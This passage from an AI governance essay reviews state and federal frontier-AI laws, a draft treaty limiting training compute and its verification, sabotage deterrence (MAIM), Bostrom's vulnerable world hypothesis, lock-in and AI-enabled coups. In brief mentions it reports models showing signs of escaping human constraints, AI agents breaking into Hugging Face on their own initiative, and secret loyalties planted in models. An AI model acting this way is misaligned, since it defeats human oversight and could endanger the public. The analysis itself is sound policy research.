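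Congress has been slower still. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) proposed a federal testing programme to give lawmakers data for later rules, but Congress has not enacted it. In mid-September 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

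In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) write that AI advances will probably outpace government action. They ask AI companies to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders can verify, but they don't regard such an agreement as a replacement for laws.

The time it takes to make a law is a strong argument for legislating early. If a law takes two years to pass and take effect, waiting for clear proof of danger means having no law for two years after the proof arrives. Early reporting duties also produce some of the evidence that later laws need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving officials a way to check their claims.

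The case against early rules is that they are often badly aimed. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. He therefore supported transparency laws first, and wants binding rules now that the risks are clearer. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. There is evidence for this view, although it also suits AI developers.

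Some of that evidence comes from the transparency laws. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model may not apply to them. California legislators chose a reasonable threshold in 2025, but within about a year better training methods had made it less effective. The law requires a state department to review the definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to act on its advice.

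The dispute is partly about which rules to pass early. A duty to report accidents, or an emergency power to halt a model, doesn't depend on a correct forecast of how AI will develop, so it is unlikely to become outdated. Detailed technical limits are much more likely to become outdated, but waiting to write them makes sense only if a legislature can act quickly once it knows more, and Congress has given little sign that it can.

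On 8 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that very large developers may spend on frontier research. It would also make them wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research, much as Amodei suggested in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development, though they support it and have advised one of its sponsors. The limits would start on 1 April 2027. The bill applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, so it would cover a company whose best models fall below SB 53's threshold.

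## A treaty against building superintelligence

No state or national law can stop another country from building superintelligence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, have drafted a treaty meant to stop every country at once. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American halt alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country, but they admit that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

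### What the draft would require

The draft sets limits on training compute, counted in operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

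These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26. People could still use existing models, and the treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor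 would have to stop making AI chips.

Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors would watch the sites with cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

A new Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections under an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The Body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

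However, the Council would have to approve each of these surprise inspections by consensus, so either power could block a search of its own territory. The 1946 quarrel over the veto was about the same problem. The draft reduces the problem somewhat by giving both powers all the Body's information and letting them gather their own intelligence.

A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the government give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or attack the facilities involved, and the Council would review that action only afterwards.

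The treaty would have no end date. It is meant to last until alignment researchers have a record of success going back years and governments have strong protections against misuse, which could take decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters first, and other countries could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

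### What inspectors could detect

The supply of new chips is the easiest part to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors could monitor that too if China joined the treaty.

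Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Large data centres use a lot of electricity and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. In one analysis of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above that size but missed the smaller ones, which look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think nobody can rule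 out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the treaty's limit:

| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Probably difficult |
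| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

A cluster far too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore exceed the limit within two weeks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking the chips themselves because they think secret data centres are hard to detect.

Informants could expose some violations that other monitoring misses. Even a secret project needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, and any of them might be frightened enough of superintelligence to report the project. The draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. This could deter a government from cheating, but it would be unwise to rely on informants. The defector who revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme came forward 17 years after the convention banning such weapons.

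Inspectors would also have to find out what registered chips are doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections at sites that are supposed to run existing models. Checking what a finished model is working on is much harder. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were too weak to advance AI research substantially, so they concentrated on preventing new training.

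That assumption is out of date, because AI already speeds up its own development. A treaty signed now would have to cover the work existing models do. According to the draft, monitoring that work would be more invasive and might become impossible.

People who follow this work disagree about how soon a treaty could operate. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside a company's employees, with access to its hardware and research, could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) says he is not an expert but thinks the technical tools are not ready. In his view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, which could reopen once better tools were available.

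Both could be right, since human inspectors may be enough to stop training at a known site but not to let its owner carry on with other work in private. If so, a pause is possible sooner than one that allows such private work to continue. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that only a small group of engineers is working on the technology.

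### How a fixed limit weakens

A limit on computing power prevents developers from reaching a capability only as long as reaching it takes more computing power than the limit allows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a developer who obeyed the limit of 10^24 operations could build a model that would have taken 36 times as many operations, or 3.6 × 10^25, when the treaty began.

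The Technical Body could hold capability constant by lowering the limit, which would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 operations after two years. But 16 H100s, the largest cluster that anyone could own without registering it, would reach that limit in 20 days, instead of the two years they would have needed to reach the original one. To restore the two-year margin, governments would have to register any cluster with more than about half the power of a single H100, so inspectors would be looking for individual chips.

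Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that efficiency triples each year, which would allow nine times as much effective training after two years. They worry that home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. One study they cite found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

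### Restrictions on research

The draft responds by restricting the research that makes training more efficient. It covers four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

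These restrictions could make the limit last much longer. If they slowed algorithmic improvement to 20 percent a year, the limit would take almost 20 years to weaken 36-fold, instead of two. Nobody knows whether they would work that well, and even if they did, the limit would have to be lowered during a treaty that lasted for decades. The restrictions would also leave developers with fewer unused discoveries, which would reduce the overhang that worries supporters of a limit on pretraining loss.

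To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the draft admits that a few researchers using ordinary hardware might escape notice. AI models that do research make enforcement harder, since officials cannot control that work by tracking where people work.

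The treaty would restrict freedom considerably. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their closest American precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret even when a private citizen discovers it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. AI research has far more civilian uses than bomb design, so officials would face many more disputes about what scientists may publish. A repressive government could also use its list of AI researchers to persecute them for other reasons.

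Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse for liberty, because an aligned superintelligence could give the handful of people who controlled it unrivalled power. This is a good argument if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, but if it is far away, the treaty would take away some freedom now to prevent a distant danger.

### What governments have agreed so far

No government has accepted anything like these limits. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. When they met at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

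CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. If their governments use it to report incidents, it could prevent one from mistaking an accident for an attack. It does not require either country to limit its AI development.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

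*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Both countries could honour it and still train any model they liked.

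Two other statements that month created no obligations. One was an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is good evidence that this fear has reached people close to power in China.

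UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He can propose a framework, but governments would have to negotiate and accept it. One year would be fast, given that the convention banning chemical weapons, which also has inspectors, took more than a decade to negotiate.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). They commit to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

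These steps may still help with a later agreement, because arms control has often begun with small measures that built confidence. But the two most important countries, the United States and China, disagree about what they would gain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to restrict trade to get an agreement. The draft treaty would give the two countries equal votes and the same training limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, which makes the treaty easier for China to accept but harder for an American president to sign.

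### The case for a treaty

A treaty could restrain every developer at once. It would greatly weaken the commercial and military reasons to race, because nobody could lawfully train a stronger model and each rival would have some assurance that the others were complying. An unnecessary halt would also be easier to reverse than a loss of control, since governments could lift the halt but people might never regain control of a superintelligence.

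Governments would also have a selfish reason to comply if they believed the danger. Unlike a bomb built in secret, a superintelligence nobody can control would give the country that built it no advantage, and that country may be among its victims. If two governments both understood this, they would be in an assurance game, where each prefers to comply as long as the other does, and inspections would only have to reassure each that the other was complying.

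The treaty also doesn't have to catch every violation to be useful. A secret project would have fewer chips and researchers than today's companies, and it could not openly recruit or learn from published work. It would probably advance more slowly, which would give other countries time to discover it. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They don't claim their treaty guarantees safety, and they write that it is hard to predict how well its safeguards would work.

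### Breakout, duration and lost benefits

The draft leaves the chips in place, so a country willing to break the treaty openly could do so quickly. If it seized a registered site with 100,000 H100s, it could pass the limit in under three hours and reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, so training it could take much longer. Still, other governments would have far less warning than the 12 months Baruch expected after the seizure of a nuclear plant.

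Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the use of existing AI in the meantime. They preferred to keep the chips and rely on strong verification and governments' willingness to enforce the treaty. Relying on enforcement is the weakest part of their plan, because the countries most able to break out of the treaty are nuclear powers, and the others might not dare to stop them.

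The treaty would also have to survive many changes of government. If it had a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 54 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 40 percent chance of lasting 30. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had no end date either, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. A government that no longer believed in the danger, or thought it had solved alignment, would be strongly tempted to leave.

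If the treaty collapsed, the race could resume with better chips and perhaps better algorithms. The delay would have been worthwhile only if people had used it to make AI safer. While the treaty held, alignment researchers could keep studying existing models, but they could not test their methods on stronger ones, so they might eventually learn little more about superintelligence by waiting longer.

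Even if a long halt worked perfectly, people would forgo whatever cures and economic growth stronger general models might have brought. They would keep today's general models and could develop specialised ones, for example for medicine, but the losses would grow with every year of the halt.

According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei said on 6 December 2026 that he supports a global, verifiable pause that includes China. He thinks the chances are "very low", particularly of keeping it in place for long, but said "we should try". He considers a patchwork more realistic. Democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies and slow China with export controls and better security, China would restrain itself somewhat for domestic political reasons, and the two sides would agree on a few limited measures.

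Amodei has an interest in the outcome, because a treaty would stop his company from training stronger models. But his estimate fits the diplomatic record, in which the United States and China have agreed to little beyond talks. Preparing for a treaty is still worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed, because much of the preparation would be useful without one. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking chips, fund research on verification and set up hotlines, all of which would also help with Amodei's patchwork. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a start on the hotlines.

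## Sabotage threats and a single controlling authority

A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop building superintelligence may try to stop it by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this and want to make it more orderly. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

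### How the threat would work

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, rivals would disrupt a project before it succeeded rather than retaliate afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can tell who carried it out.

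They think a state that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, including their nuclear forces. A state that lost control of the system would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore have reason to act in either case, and promises of peaceful use would not reassure them. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the first danger in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

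Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses, from the least to the most violent:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building and where.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

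States would explain this ladder to each other in advance, so nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They would also build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff would hold for some years, until states could add inspections to it. The threat of sabotage would remain as a way to enforce whatever the states had agreed.

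### Seeing the danger in time

Each government would have to know how far its rival had got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither can know this reliably. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Analysts would have to watch many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than they could report it. Espionage can also make the race worse, since the secrets that reveal a rival's progress also help the spy's own country catch up.

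A government could lose everything by missing a rival's breakthrough, or start a war by reacting to a false alarm. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that the rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if the rival were close, and 5 percent of the time if it were not. Only about 27 percent of alarms would then be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be wrong.

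Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for dialogue and inspection would help. They are right that states would spy on each other anyway. But a government that has publicly promised to attack under certain conditions will find it harder to ignore an ambiguous intelligence report.

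It would also need to decide what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is fully automated AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems design the next generation without people. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty against superintelligence, objects that this process might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years under most projections, and that inspections would make it possible to agree on earlier limits.

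They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would recognise a national blackout, whereas AI is taking over research gradually. Even with Anthropic's private data, METR could not determine whether the company's July models had crossed a warning threshold, and foreign spies would usually know less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If so, there may never be one moment that clearly justifies an attack.

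### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Sabotage looks feasible for now. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that most AI laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Mazarr restates their objection, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both sides could be right, because ruining one training run is much easier than destroying a national AI industry.

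Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter a determined state, since giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Suppose success is worth 10 to the state, and failure would leave it no worse off than giving up. It should then try however small its chance of success. If failure brought an extra penalty of 1, it should still try whenever that chance was better than 1 in 11.

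Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against such a state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If its rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest methods, it would have a reason to choose safer ones. And if it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would at least know its intentions.

These are good reasons to expect some delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence could slow the most advanced projects for a while but is unlikely to stop progress permanently. Deterrence has one clear advantage over racing. A state in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding up itself, but under mutual deterrence it has to slow down too.

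Nobody knows whether states could keep the sabotage limited. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even an accident might trigger a conflict. If a swarm of AI agents broke into a foreign data centre on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim could easily mistake this for government sabotage.

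Better security would make the standoff more dangerous in one way. If a company kept out hackers and spies, rival countries would have only the more severe forms of attack left, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then depend solely on the threat of missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. But companies need strong security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, so MAIM partly conflicts with an important protection against misuse.

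Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect and disperse their facilities so that an attack would achieve little. He points out that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the same history in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* and also recommend a more resilient AI industry. This approach would probably lower the risk of war, at least if power shifts gradually. But it would not slow AI development, so it would give researchers no extra time to prevent a loss of control.

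### The urn of inventions

MAIM is meant for a few powerful states. It would not help if a technology let small groups cause a catastrophe, because a government cannot deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would protect civilization from such technologies. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

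His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In the imagined world, the government might close physics departments and ban glass, but other scientists would rediscover the method and people would hide the materials. Among millions of people able to destroy a city, some would do it.

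The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom means devastation at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

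- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every serious crime before it happens.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

A world could be vulnerable in four ways.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
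|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain from doing something devastating | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that reasonable precautions miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

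Bostrom describes a race to superintelligence as type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. An AI model that let anyone create a pandemic would fit type 1. A superintelligence that every government wrongly agreed was safe would fit type 0.

### Policing everyone and governing every state

Bostrom first considers less drastic remedies. He thinks ending all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. Governments could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this may only buy time.

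Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the type 1 risk. Suppose nobody knows how many people would have to try to destroy civilization with the new technology before it fell, and the number is equally likely to fall within each of six successive powers of ten. Halving the number of people who would try is a drop of only 0.3 of a power of ten, which reduces the risk by about 5 percent. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5 or 10 percent.

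He concludes that a general ability to deal with black balls would require extremely effective policing within every country and a form of global governance that can make states cooperate. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

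Even this might not be enough. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 of them in the world. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Civilization might survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight pathogen releases that could each kill billions. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 8,000, the police would need to keep their chance of missing any given person below about 1 in 76,000.

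Global governance is necessary because a single country that refused to police its citizens could become a base for attacks on all the others. It would also address type 2a by forbidding every state to use the technology destructively and enforcing the ban. Bostrom writes that policing and governance together would be enough for "most" vulnerabilities. They would not be enough for type 0, where even a well-coordinated world would go ahead with a technology because it mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the danger. A world government that wrongly judged superintelligence to be safe could therefore cause a catastrophe itself.

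Bostrom's conclusion is much more conditional than it is reputed to be. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that, if it is true, people have a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance. But he does not claim that this reason outweighs those against them, which he largely leaves aside. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and screening laboratory staff.

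Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to dismiss. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Governments might therefore want to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch the system on for its own purposes.

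### One project or many owners

A single international AI project would centralise much less power than a world government. If the leading countries built advanced AI together, they would have no reason to cut precautions to beat each other. Forethought, a research group, proposes modelling the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a few important decisions. Their voting power would depend on how much they had invested.

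The plan gives up some equality to make American agreement more likely and decisions faster. But the other members might have little influence over decisions outside their list, and the most dangerous decisions could be hard to foresee. Countries outside the project could also keep racing against it. If China stayed out, it might see the project as the bid for dominance that MAIM was supposed to punish.

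In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers to leave AGI development to one or more companies and let people worldwide buy shares in them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The host government would set safety rules and could block products or halt development, but it would promise not to seize the companies. Foreign governments could also invest, perhaps up to 20 percent each, so that rivals would share in the profits and have less reason to race or commit sabotage.

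Bostrom thinks property law may be more dependable than a new institution that governments design in a hurry. He also defends the model as fairer than an American state project, which would exclude almost 96 percent of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is still extremely unequal.

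Owning shares is also different from having control. In Bostrom's illustration, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on their class. If founders held 1 percent of the shares, all in the top class, and the public held the rest, all in the lowest class, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread the votes widely as well, but Anthropic, for example, will leave a majority of votes with its founders.

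Bostrom's model is easy to adopt because it is close to the way companies already develop AI, but it leaves most of the safety problem to the host government. He says that he does not propose it with very high conviction. The race would continue if several companies competed. A single company might end the race, but its managers and its government would have extraordinary power.

### When the authority is the danger

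An institution that can stop every dangerous AI project can also stop projects that threaten only its own power. Its officials might make an honest mistake, and nobody else would be strong enough to correct it. A faction might also capture the institution. If the chance of capture were 0.5 percent a year, the chance over a century would be about 39 percent.

Ordinary dictatorships do end. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask whether one that relied on advanced AI would have to. Past regimes have fallen to foreign armies, rebellions, the deaths of their leaders, and new technologies or values that their founders had not expected. An institution that dominated the world and did all its essential work with AI could remove most of these causes:

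- It would have no foreign rival, and it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent one from forming.
- Its AI workers would not grow old, and if they were properly aligned, they would not rebel.
- It could store a detailed record of its original values in many places, with error correction that kept the copies accurate for millions of years.
- When a new question arose, it could restart an unchanged copy of an early AI system and ask it what to do. It could also consult many copies and follow the majority, so that one system's changing values would not matter.

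Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They claim only that this will become technically feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume that somebody solves alignment. If nobody does, they think misaligned AI systems may rule instead.

They do not consider all lock-in bad, since the same methods could preserve democracy or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. But a permanent guarantee of safety would have to survive every later government and change of opinion, so it would need much the same stability that could make a tyranny permanent. People could not easily keep the power to correct mistakes in the guarantee without also keeping the power to abolish it.

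A small group might seize power well before anyone built a world authority. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways AI could make this easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might keep after the army or the government had adopted them. Or a few people could have sole use of systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

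Centralising AI development increases the third danger, because a single project has no competitor with similar systems. Secrecy would make it worse. In his paper on open investment, Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. A secret AI project might have just as few people able to object, and the technology it built could help its leaders take power.

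### Dividing control

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and that outside experts examine the models for secret loyalties. They also want military AI to obey the law instead of one commander, and several groups to have access to the most powerful systems. These measures would make a coup harder without requiring a world authority. But they depend on outsiders finding a loyalty that a skilled developer has tried to hide, which nobody can yet do reliably.

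Another safeguard is to require several independent parties to approve the most dangerous actions. Bostrom suggests this for surveillance systems, which could also hide any information officials did not need. Hendrycks and colleagues propose off-switches that rival states would hold jointly. Bostrom similarly imagines that a set number of parties could together disable the hardware of an AI company whose host government had broken its promises.

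Choosing how many approvals to require is difficult. Suppose five parties each have a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing to act in an emergency. If three approvals are enough, there is about a 0.9 percent chance that corrupt parties could misuse the system, and the same chance that too many parties would refuse to act in an emergency. If all five must approve, the chance of misuse falls to about 0.001 percent, but the chance that someone blocks a necessary action rises to 41 percent. The draft treaty's consensus rule for surprise inspections has the same drawback.

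The calculation also assumes that the parties fail independently. Five governments that took advice from the same AI model could all make the same mistake, and a secret loyalty in that model could corrupt all of them at once. To keep control divided, they would need separate staff, separate sources of information and AI systems from different developers. Those AI systems would be hard to get under a single project, because it is supposed to be the only developer at the frontier.

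## Adapting step by step without one master arrangement

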